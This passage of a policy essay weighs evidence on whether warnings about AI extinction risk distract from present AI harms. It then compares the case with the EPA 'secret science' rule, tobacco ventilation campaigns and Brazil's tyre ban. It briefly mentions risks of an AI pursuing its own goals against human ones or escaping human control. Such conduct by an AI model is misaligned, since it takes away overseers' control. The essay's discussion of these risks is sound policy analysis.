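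Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

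The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
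| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. Distraction should also have lowered their ratings of immediate risks, but only one of those ratings fell. In Study 2, participants who had read about extinction expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. Study 3 did not reproduce this result. Hoes and Gilardi call the findings mixed and conclude that there is no consistent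 evidence of distraction.

Study 3 found no significant effect, which doesn't show that there was none, but the study was large enough to narrow the possibilities. Its coefficients and unadjusted p-values imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly -0.2 to +0.4 for impact and -0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood. American readers' concern may have fallen by about 0.2 points, but a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. Study 3 had no British participants, so the earlier fall may still have been mainly among British readers.

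Study 1 suggests that worry about catastrophe may increase worry about present harms rather than reduce it. People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. The estimates in Study 3 have the same sign but are too weak to confirm this.

In every group, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact. This is odd, because existential harm could mean the end of humanity, so they may not have taken the question literally.

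No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. A commentary called *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats them as settling the matter and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes claimed less in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Seven months after the experiments appeared, El Louadi (2025) restated the distraction claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that talk of extinction distracts from surveillance by companies and the concentration of computing power in a few hands. Neither is among the harms that Hoes and Gilardi found people most worried about.

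Reading five headlines is also a brief exposure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. An event like that could in principle displace other concerns even if a few headlines would not. Testing this would require asking the audience about discrimination and fraud as well, and comparing their answers with those of an audience that had heard a talk about something else.

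### From readers to institutions

Even a perfect experiment on readers would leave most of the distraction argument untested. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated each kind of risk on its own scale, so they could give both an eight, but a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose which risk to spend it on. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks and to support a petition for responsible AI development, but they base their test of distraction on the separate ratings.

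Asking about a subject in a survey also brings it to mind. Someone who hasn't thought about biased hiring software for months may still rate it as a serious problem when asked. Legislators and editors mostly act on issues that already have their attention, so a subject can drop off their agendas while measured public concern about it stays the same.

Agendas are hard to measure, too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature held four hearings on AI last year, all about present harms, and holds ten this year, five about present harms and five about extinction. The share of hearings about present harms has fallen from all to half, but their number has risen from four to five. A critic can cite the share and a defender can cite the number, but neither will have shown whether displacement happened, because without the talk of extinction the legislature might have held eight hearings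 on present harms this year, or only three.

There is no good estimate of that third figure. A researcher might get one by following two similar legislatures, only one of which took up the risk of extinction, or a single legislature just before and after an unexpected event such as the extinction statement of May 2023. Either way, the researcher would have to allow for growing interest in AI of every kind.

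### What happened in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues argue that present harms continued to receive attention in the year when extinction became a mainstream subject. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights that summer and autumn. This is evidence against the crudest version of the distraction argument, that talk of extinction displaces all other concerns. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because a long executive order can mention every concern and a bill that doesn't pass requires little of its sponsor.

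They also point to Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics", which were more common after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news, than in the months before. But ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, so these searches may have grown less than they would have without the talk of extinction. A simple statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI linked a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk to a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright, and to a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that nothing it left out affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe when news stories were constantly breaking.

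Some prominent critics of AI companies, including Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to answer the warnings. If so, talk of extinction made these critics better known, though a larger audience for them does not by itself give people more protection from unfair software.

A last comparison, with environmentalism, doesn't help much. Few people complain that talk of climate catastrophe distracts from overfishing or habitat loss, but nearly everyone who cares about present damage to the climate also cares about speculative damage. By contrast, a large group of people care only about AI's present harms. They would complain whether or not talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from those harms, while environmentalists might not complain even if it was happening in their field.

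### Counting bills and documents

A newer and much larger count, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), covered 210 state AI bills. Bills on frontier and foundation models made up 2.9 per cent of these, or about six bills, and bills on "AI safety" made up 5.4 per cent. The shares were higher for bills on high-risk automated decisions (11.7 per cent), employment (9.6 per cent) and health (8.8 per cent).

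Chatbots accounted for only 3.8 per cent of that total. A year later, in 2026, state legislators introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states and passed at least a dozen, far more than in any other category of AI law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine represents start-ups and dislikes differing state rules, which may affect its tone, but it has no obvious reason to favour one category over another in its count. Frontier bills also advanced. Illinois considered one that would require outside audits from 2028, and OpenAI endorsed it after opposing similar bills in the past.

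*Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that frontier models, chatbots, automated decisions and pricing algorithms were each under consideration in at least a dozen states. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, slightly behind the previous year's pace.

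So state legislators have not abandoned present harms to focus on extinction risk. The counts can't show whether they would have done even more about present harms without frontier bills, because counting bills is a poor way to measure effort. One contested frontier bill can take up more of a committee's year than ten short bills on deepfakes. A better test, which none of these counts provides, would compare states that debated a frontier bill with similar states that didn't, looking at how many present-harm bills each passed before and after.

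The alarm of September 2026 may allow a cleaner test. Most states had finished legislating by July, so it came too late to affect their 2026 bills. If legislators who followed it closely introduce fewer present-harm bills in 2027 than their earlier records predict, and other legislators do not, that would be evidence of displacement.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposed laws, executive orders and agency papers. They recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it set out specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph. A document could mention several risks. The table shows nine of the 24 risks.

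| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
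| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Interactions among many AI systems | 9 | 1 |

A supporter of the distraction argument could point out that more documents mention dangerous capabilities than mention discrimination. An opponent could reply that only 38 of the 684 documents mention the scenario most people associate with AI doom, a system that turns against human goals, which is the same number that mention environmental harm. Documents that mention discrimination are also more likely to set out measures against it than documents on either catastrophic subject are to set out measures against that subject.

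Harm to jobs and to the environment gets very little attention. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws and other instruments from 0 to 3 on how well they covered 29 kinds of risk. The average score was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. Only one person did the scoring, but the result agrees with the federal count.

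However, the neglect of a present harm does not show that talk of catastrophe displaced it. Hung and colleagues suggest that the gaps occur where a harm is indirect or slow to build up, technically or politically complex, or not clearly anyone's responsibility. Their explanation also covers why only nine documents address interactions among many AI systems. Safety researchers worry about this danger too, but talk of catastrophe has evidently not moved it up the federal agenda.

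The totals pool six years of documents, so they can't show whether anything changed in 2023. Splitting the count by year would be an obvious next step, but some problems would remain. The count gives a narrow proposal as much weight as a major executive order, and the collection leaves out general laws, such as civil-rights statutes, that protect people from discrimination without mentioning AI. A language model classified the documents, and MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which draws on the same collection, reports that the model tends to credit documents with covering a risk when they merely use governance language.

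### News coverage and grants

Newspapers are a likely place for talk of catastrophe to displace coverage of present harms, because an editor has a limited number of technology reporters. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) write in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that much of the English-language press amplified talk of catastrophic risk throughout 2023. Hoes and Gilardi similarly claim, citing research on British headlines, that alarmist coverage of AI often follows themes of existential risk.

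Both claims are about how much newspapers wrote about catastrophe, so they don't show whether that coverage displaced other stories. Testing for displacement would also require counting stories about welfare software, wrongful arrests and deepfakes, and checking whether they became rarer than usual in weeks when extinction was in the news. Even a fall in those weeks might only be a delay, if editors ran the stories two weeks later.

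There is less evidence on grants, and it is older. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant to the League, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. Ford also gave Timnit Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying by when.

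These grants make it hard to argue that funding for work on present harms disappeared in 2023. But foundations plan months ahead, so Ford may have settled its August grants before alarm about catastrophe could affect them. The grants also come from donors who had already chosen to support this work. A shift of money away from present harms would appear first among donors who were undecided or who split a budget between present harms and catastrophic risks. Tracking how those donors divided their money from 2022 onwards, and which applications they turned down, would be a much better test than adding up Ford's grants.

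### The best case for displacement

The most persuasive evidence that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harms comes from international meetings. Domínguez Hernández and eleven co-authors, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argue that the British government's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, both in 2023, prioritized speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety. They call the result a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the ones governments discussed.

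To show what the governments were missing, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted what they found into 14 categories. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination. The review shows that research on these harms existed, but they describe the governments' agendas without counting what the agendas covered.

At the summit, at least, a rough count supports the claim that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harms, and suggests that Nick Clegg's complaint about the event had some merit. Of the four roundtables on risks, three covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together.

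Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. The summit's organisers gave much the same reason, saying that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This is a sensible division of labour if those bodies and governments do their share. But if the officials who had worked on discrimination spent the following year setting up AI safety institutes, the focus on catastrophe would have displaced work on present harms. Comparing staff numbers and budgets in the ministries that attended with those in countries that stayed away would help show which happened.

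Not everyone in Britain accepted the summit's priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee judged fears about human existence to be exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. The committee did not dismiss the risk of catastrophe altogether, but the summit had plainly not determined the committee's priorities.

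For the European Union, the case rests on the sequence Kayser-Bril traced, from the Commission president's talk of extinction to her push to weaken the AI Act. Kayser-Bril also explains how the first could have led to the second. European politicians had been working on discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and regulating these problems threatened AI companies' profits. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and let companies argue that only they could control what they had built. Politicians and journalists probably also found the end of civilisation easier to relate to than statistical bias.

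The explanation is plausible. Kayser-Bril compares it with Elon Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, an untested transport system that he says Musk used in 2013 to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California. But the explanation concerns what companies wanted, and the Commission may have had other reasons, such as the cost of complying with the Act.

Knowing which rules the Commission wanted to relax could help distinguish these explanations. If fear of extinction had redirected it, we would expect it to have become stricter about the most powerful models while relaxing the rules on hiring software. If it wanted to relax both, worries about cost and competitiveness are the more likely cause. Kayser-Bril says only that the Commission's president wanted to water down much of the Act.

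### Whether attention has to come from somewhere

These disputes stem from a disagreement about whether attention is zero-sum. Swoboda and colleagues think it often isn't. They argue that extinction could come about in many ways, so people who worry about it are drawn into thinking about other risks, and that rules on today's AI may make a later catastrophe less likely. They add that a company would be foolish to spread fear of extinction as a distraction, because frightened legislators tend to regulate more.

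The last point overlooks that frightened legislators may also turn to the people who seem to understand the danger, as the Commission's president seemed to do when she praised the companies' voluntary rules. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. They take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm, but it could just as well have wanted silence about its own products and plenty of discussion of distant harms.

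They do accept that some trade-offs are real. One of their examples is removing bias and abuse from a model's training data, which may be well worth doing to reduce discrimination but useless for preventing a system from escaping human control. An engineer who spends a month on it can't spend that month on something else.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, concedes that time and money are finite, but argues that this is a reason to address present harms and catastrophic risks together, because specialists who work apart waste effort. Price also quotes the point that early decisions about a technology can constrain later ones, so rules made for present harms affect what regulators can do about catastrophe. This is good advice for people dividing a budget, but they may not follow it.

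Whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another probably depends on whose attention it is. A newspaper reader can worry about both. Public interest in AI has also been growing, and that growth can come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI. Displacement is much more likely where the time, staff or money set aside for AI is fixed, as with a regulator's AI team, a two-day summit or a foundation's technology programme.

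### Readers, legislatures and funders

There is reasonably good evidence that a few headlines about extinction leave American readers' concern about present harms roughly unchanged, to within a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. The British result is less certain, and nobody has tested the effect of years of such headlines.

In American state legislatures, bills on present harms far outnumber bills on frontier AI, so the strong claim that talk of extinction has crowded out work on present harms is false there. No one has tested the weaker claim that there would have been more or better bills without such talk. At the international summit in Britain, by contrast, catastrophe did take up most of the discussion of risk, although no one has shown that present harms lost protection as a result.

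Almost nothing is established about funders except that some large American foundations kept paying for work on present harms in 2023. A legislator who hears that money is moving away from research on discrimination should ask which donor moved it and when.

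## Three earlier well-founded arguments that were applied selectively

Better evidence may one day show that talk of extinction does take effort away from present harms. Legislators would then face a true argument that some companies apply only where it suits them. Governments have dealt with this problem in three earlier cases. Scientists had good reasons for wanting research data to be public, and regulators acted on those reasons selectively. Tobacco companies did the same with engineers' good reasons for wanting buildings ventilated, and Brazil did so with its own good reasons for wanting fewer short-lived tyres.

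### Open data and the Environmental Protection Agency

Checking a study's calculations requires its raw data, which medical researchers seldom publish. Ioannidis (2018), in *All science should inform policy and regulation*, describes a random sample of 268 biomedical papers from 2000 to 2014. None shared all its raw data, and only one shared a full research protocol. He estimates that independent teams have reanalysed all the raw data of fewer than one study in a thousand.

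Regulators have the same problem. When a company wants to register a pesticide, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can disregard any study that breaks its laboratory rules, which require the company to keep the raw data. EPA cannot hold university researchers to these rules, and they may share all, some or none of their data when asked. *Data Disclosure for Chemical Evaluations* therefore recommended that EPA disclose enough about the research behind each decision for outsiders to reanalyse it. Lynn Goldman and Ellen Silbergeld (2013), in *Access to Chemical Data Used in Regulatory Decision Making*, replied that replication means running a new study to test the same hypothesis, not reanalysing the original data. On their definition, a regulator can have good reason to trust a finding whose raw data are private if other studies have reached it independently.

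Tobacco companies saw another use for these principles. In December 1996, the lawyer Christopher Horner sent R.J. Reynolds a plan for dealing with the EPA, which he expected to re-examine secondhand smoke. In the *Horner Memo to R.J. Reynolds* (1996), he warned that there was "virtually no chance" of change if the campaign focused on tobacco smoke. He proposed to address "process as opposed to scientific substance" and to build "explicit procedural hurdles" for the agency's scientific reports. Reynolds would lead from behind the scenes, and the National Association of Manufacturers would lead publicly because nobody associated it with one industry.

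Horner suggested four criteria for "sound science". Outsiders should have a fair chance to review and influence a report. The public should be able to follow the steps that led to it. The record should be enough to reproduce the conclusion, and independent groups with the same knowledge should reach the same conclusion. Most scientists would accept all four. Horner wanted to try them out on reports his client disliked, and to have those reports sent back to the agency or put on hold in the meantime. He may have sincerely believed that the EPA distorted its science, as he repeatedly wrote, but he started from his client's interests and looked for principles that would serve them.

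*Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) describes a similar campaign by Philip Morris to dispute the link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. In the late 1990s the company pushed for laws that would open up confidential research data, so that it could reanalyse them using industry-written quality standards. It formed coalitions with other companies, sponsored symposia on "research integrity" and drafted language for the laws.

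In 2000 Congress passed the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the scientific information they release and to answer complaints about it. Jim Tozzi, a former White House budget official who by then led the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, wrote the act. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Learning to Love the Data Quality Act* quotes him as later saying, "There's no doubt that we were funded by industry."

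The act's scope shows how selectively its backers applied the principle. According to UCSF's *Unprecedented industry backed laws limit public safety study shows* (2005), an announcement of Baba and colleagues' study, the act covers government-sponsored research but not industry-funded research. A tobacco company can therefore use it to challenge a federally funded study of secondhand smoke, but a public-health group can't use it to challenge the company's own study, even though poor data make a study unreliable whoever paid for it.

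Two veterans of the tobacco campaigns later helped Donald Trump's first administration take over EPA. The Intercept's *Republicans Want to Make the EPA Great Again by Gutting Health Regulations* (2017) reports that Horner was on the administration's landing team at the agency. Steve Milloy, who had run a "sound science" coalition that Philip Morris initially funded, was also on the team. DeSmog's *Scott Pruitt's Secret Science Plan Was Developed to Defend Tobacco* reports that Milloy told The New Yorker he had been working on the issue for 20 years.

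The Nation's *Trump's EPA Is Promoting a Conspiracy Theory Created by Big Tobacco* traces the EPA's later data rule to Horner's memo. The link is real but looser than the headline suggests. Horner's four criteria would have let the public retrace an agency's reasoning, but they did not require researchers to publish data about the people they studied. Philip Morris's campaign is a closer ancestor of the rule. Concluding from this history that open data are bad for science would be the genetic fallacy again.

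EPA proposed the rule in April 2018, under the title "Strengthening Transparency in Regulatory Science". As Ioannidis described it, the proposal would have barred the agency from basing regulations on a study unless all the raw data were public and others could reproduce the results. The final version, published in January 2021, was milder and required EPA to give less weight to research with non-public data, according to E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule*.

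Both versions were hardest on studies of pollution and health, which often depend on medical records that researchers have promised to keep private. Removing names does not always protect patients' privacy, because people can sometimes identify a patient from the remaining details. Rice, testifying to Congress for a respiratory medicine society with 16,000 members, had "serious concerns" about how the proposal would affect patients whose illnesses air pollution makes worse.

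### What the supporters of open data did

Several prominent scientists who had campaigned for open data kept supporting the principle while objecting to EPA's misuse of it in the rule, which used their language. In May 2018 the editors of five major journals published a statement of alarm. The heads of six journals or publishers, including Science, Nature and The Lancet, issued another in November 2019. In *Joint statement on EPA proposed rule and public availability of data (2019)*, Thorp, Skipper and colleagues repeated their support for open sharing of data, explained why some studies can't share all their data, and objected to ignoring evidence for that reason. They also warned that even if EPA didn't apply the standard to existing regulations, it could apply it whenever it updated one, and then set aside decades of research on subjects such as air quality and asthma.

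Ioannidis wrote that the rule would practically eliminate science from the agency's decisions, even though he had more reason than most to welcome it, having argued in 2005 that most published research findings are false. He thought a government that wanted open data should use its position as a major funder to make sharing the default in future research, and keep using older studies while taking their weaknesses into account.

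Ioannidis gave the reanalysis of two large American studies linking air pollution to deaths as an example of how to check important research thoroughly. The Health Effects Institute had independent investigators reanalyse both. Some of the institute's funders may have hoped for the opposite conclusions, but Ioannidis calls the studies exemplary and their evidence particularly strong. EPA could have asked for more reanalysis of this kind without asking anyone to publish patients' records.

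He also worried that scientists who felt under attack might start to insist that research had no problem with reproducibility, which he considered untrue. When a company borrows the distraction argument, people who make it in good faith face a similar temptation. So do their critics, who may start to deny that present harms are neglected at all.

EPA received more than 590,000 comments on the rule, but the scientists' objections did not decide its fate. EPA published the final rule on 6 January 2021, two weeks before Joe Biden took office, and it took effect the same day. Later that month a federal judge, Brian Morris, found that the agency had illegally fast-tracked the rule and wrongly classified it as a matter of internal procedure (Office of Rep. Suzanne Bonamici, *Committee Members Celebrate Vacating of EPA Rule to Censor Science*, 2021).

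That finding left the rule without a legal basis, because EPA had relied only on its "housekeeping" authority, which lets an agency organise its own work but not make substantive rules. Under its new leadership, EPA asked the court to cancel the rule, and the environmental groups that had sued did not object. On 1 February the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) cancelled the rule, which had lasted 26 days. In its two-page order, the court did not discuss whether regulators should rely on confidential data.

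Since the court never considered the principle, a later administration was free to use it again. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which tells every federal agency to use science that is reproducible, transparent and free of conflicts of interest, among other things. AM 920 The Answer's *How Trump's 'gold standard' politicizes federal science* argues that the order revives many features of the EPA rule. The order's wording on data is more careful than the rule's. It asks agencies to publish influential data they already hold "to the extent practicable" and exempts sensitive personal information. It also tells officials to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality, with transparency as only one consideration.

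The order's main weakness is that a senior appointee at each agency, usually chosen for political reasons, oversees the process that judges alleged violations. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes many of the practices the order names, objected to this in *COS Statement on "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order* (2025). It also objected that the order sets demanding standards for scientific evidence but none for other kinds of information, so an official could dismiss an imperfect study and rely on ideology instead. The centre's director, Brian Nosek, had told Congress in 2017 and 2019 that policymakers should encourage openness while using the best evidence available.

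Nearly 4,900 scientists and others signed a letter calling the order a "Fool's Gold" standard. But a spokeswoman for the White House science office told Nature (2025) that it would rebuild public trust through "common-sense scientific principles", and the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed it in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*.

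How agencies apply the order is better evidence. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) lists a proposed change to how the agency evaluates the risks of chemicals already on the market. EPA would adopt the order's definition of the weight of evidence, which fits the stated aim. It would also gain discretion to choose which uses of a chemical, and which routes of exposure, to evaluate. That discretion might make evaluations faster, but it is hard to see how leaving out a route of exposure makes the science more transparent or reproducible. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) go further in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, accusing agencies of citing the "gold standard" to remove scientific information from public view. They campaign for public access to environmental data, so their claim should be checked against the individual removals.

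### Tobacco companies and indoor air

Stale indoor air is bad for people. Carbon monoxide from a faulty heater can kill, and infections spread more easily in a crowded room with little fresh air. Ventilation helps with both, and it also thins tobacco smoke. If the air in a room is well mixed, the concentration of smoke settles at

C = S / Q

where S is the amount of smoke that smokers produce in an hour and Q is the volume of clean air that enters in an hour. Doubling the clean air halves the smoke. Removing 99 per cent of it takes a hundred times as much clean air, which in most bars would mean a gale. A smoking ban reduces S to zero. Ventilation is therefore a good answer to many problems with indoor air and a poor substitute for a ban.

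Tobacco companies promoted ventilation as a substitute for smoking bans, and their own papers, made public by US lawsuits, show why. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes a plan that the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, approved in April 1991. The institute wanted to stop EPA from releasing its assessment of the risks of secondhand smoke and to hold off new laws at every level of government. That August, its executives considered research projects directed at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator. The stated aim was to "encourage adoption of a ventilation standard" and discourage a smoking ban.

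The executives also wanted to discourage any standard that required separate ventilation for smoking areas. This is the clearest sign of selective application in the tobacco case, because it shows that the institute wanted a ventilation standard only if it was too weak to interfere with smoking. Separate ventilation keeps smokers' air away from everyone else, so anyone promoting ventilation for health would have wanted it at least as much as they wanted ordinary fans.

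Philip Morris took the idea abroad in the 1990s, as *The so-called "Spanish model"* recounts. Its programmes went by the name of "accommodation":

- "Courtesy of Choice" gave smokers and non-smokers separate rooms, with ventilation to keep them apart.
- "Traditional Hospitality" promised more comfort in small bars and restaurants without separating anyone.
- "A Smoking Place" put smoking lounges in large public spaces such as Spanish airports.

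An international association of hotels and restaurants ran the programmes with public relations firms and ventilation experts, but Philip Morris planned, supervised and paid for them. Philip Morris's written objective was to encourage self-regulation and "preserve the social acceptability of smoking". A café owner who joined may have cared only about customers' comfort, much as the Baptists in Yandle's story cared only about curbing drinking.

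In China, British American Tobacco promoted air filtration in airports, hotels, restaurants and casinos. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* quotes company papers that describe accommodation as a "route to avoid smoking bans" and a way to lobby for the "delay of further restrictions on public smoking". The company also set out to train Chinese hospitality groups to argue for self-regulation.

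These documents are much better evidence of motive than anything available about most AI companies, because they were written for internal use. But they are plans, and a plan to delay a law does not prove that the company delayed it.

In April 1994, OSHA gave the tobacco industry a chance to show that it cared about indoor air by proposing a rule on air quality in workplaces that allowed smoking. The hearings drew more than 115,000 comments, most of which the industry had solicited to resist regulation. OSHA withdrew the proposal in 2001.

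The engineers who design ventilation were the best placed to judge the ventilation argument, and they eventually limited it themselves. In 2005 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, concluded that banning smoking was the only effective way to remove the health risk of smoke indoors. The engineers reached that conclusion without giving up anything true about ventilation, and they still recommended fresh air for other purposes.

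Smoking restrictions still spread, though slowly in some places. Spain's 2006 law let the owners of small bars and restaurants decide whether to allow smoking, much as tobacco companies had wanted, and five years later Spain banned smoking in all bars and restaurants. The companies weren't solely responsible for the delay, because many owners feared losing customers. According to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, local campaigns for smoke-free policies in American apartment buildings succeeded despite the industry's efforts and may have helped persuade the federal government to make public housing smoke-free.

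The companies later disagreed with one another. When the European Union consulted on smoke-free policy, Philip Morris supported a total ban in general indoor public spaces, while an alliance of other manufacturers took a different position. *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy* explains that Philip Morris wanted an exemption for tobacco that isn't burned and wanted to promote smokeless products as less harmful. Some public-health experts also favoured safer products, so the company had replaced one respectable argument with another that suited its newer business. Anyone who had judged smoking bans by whether tobacco companies opposed them would then have had to change their mind, though the smoke was as harmful as before.

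### Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres

A retreaded tyre is an old casing with a new outer layer of rubber. It wears out sooner than a new tyre, so a country that imports retreads gets more waste tyres for the same amount of driving. Mosquitoes that carry dengue breed in rainwater that collects in dumped tyres, and burning tyres release benzene and mercury. Brazil banned imports of retreads for these reasons, and in 2005 the European Communities, which then represented the EU in trade matters, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

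By then the ban had two gaps. Brazil had exempted retreads from its partners in MERCOSUR, the South American trade bloc, after losing a case that Uruguay brought against the ban before a MERCOSUR tribunal. Brazilian courts had also issued injunctions that let companies import used tyres, despite a separate ban on those. A Brazilian firm could therefore import a worn European tyre, retread it and sell it in Brazil, but a European firm could not retread the same tyre and sell it there.

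Imports of used tyres defeated the purpose of the ban. Retreading an old Brazilian casing keeps it off the dump for a while, but retreading an imported one leaves the Brazilian tyre unused and adds another that will soon have to be disposed of.

The WTO decides such cases in stages. A panel hears the case first, and the Appellate Body, which reviewed the panel's legal reasoning in December 2007, can uphold or reverse its findings. The law comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and the test runs as follows:

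1. **Does the measure break a general rule?** The agreement does not normally allow a government to ban imports, so Brazil needed an exception.
2. **Is there a valid reason?** Article XX(b) permits measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The judges ask how much the measure contributes to that aim, how badly it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would do as well.
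3. **Does the government apply the measure fairly?** The opening paragraph of Article XX, known as the chapeau, forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same situation. It also forbids disguised restrictions on trade.

According to *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative, the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that Brazil's ban could count as necessary and was "provisionally justified". Neither the European Communities' commercial interest in selling retreads nor any advantage that Brazilian retreaders gained from the ban weakened Brazil's health argument.

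The panel and the Appellate Body disagreed about how to judge fairness. The panel asked how many tyres came in through each gap, and considered the MERCOSUR exemption unjustifiable only if it let in enough retreads to undermine the ban significantly. The Appellate Body rejected that approach and asked whether the reason for treating countries differently was related to the ban's aim, according to a summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

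If the exemption let in one Uruguayan retread for every hundred retreads the ban kept out, that tyre would hardly matter on the panel's approach, but the Appellate Body would still consider why Brazil let it in. A Uruguayan retread wears out as fast as a European one and holds as much rainwater. Brazil had exempted it because of a tribunal's ruling on regional trade, which was a real reason but had nothing to do with mosquitoes or fires. The Appellate Body found that both the exemption and the injunctions made the application of the ban arbitrary or unjustifiable, and a disguised restriction on trade.

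An exemption that served the health aim could have survived a legal challenge. For example, if Brazil had allowed retreads from any country that took back its worn-out tyres, it would have distinguished between countries by the waste they left behind.

The test does not depend on anyone's motives, because the Appellate Body could compare the reason for each gap in the ban with the reason for the ban itself. Brazil did not create the MERCOSUR exemption to favour its partners, and it could fairly say that a tribunal had required it. The government was therefore applying its health argument selectively without necessarily being opportunistic. Companies that won injunctions to import used tyres look more like opportunists, although they may never have claimed to care about waste.

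The ban lost the protection of Article XX, so Brazil had to bring it into line with the agreement, but the WTO let Brazil choose how. It could drop the ban, or keep it and close the gaps. Tyrepress' *WTO Interim Panel Rules for EU in Brazil Retread Dispute* (2007) reported that Brazilian officials were fairly pleased with the panel's interim report when they received it in March 2007, and expected to keep the ban with "only modest adjustments".

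They were largely right. In 2009 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled against imports of used tyres, and Brazil told the WTO that it would refuse import licences for used and retreaded tyres from any country. The European Communities had won the case, but European retreads stayed out. Losing the case led Brazil to a ban without exceptions by origin, which was better for anyone who supported the ban because of dengue.

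### When misuse changed the outcome

Misuse worked best when delay was all a company needed. Each year of argument over whether filters could replace smoking bans in China gave British American Tobacco another year of sales, so even a full public rebuttal came too late to undo what the company had gained. A company fighting a frontier AI rule is in a similar position if the legislature meets for only a few months a year.

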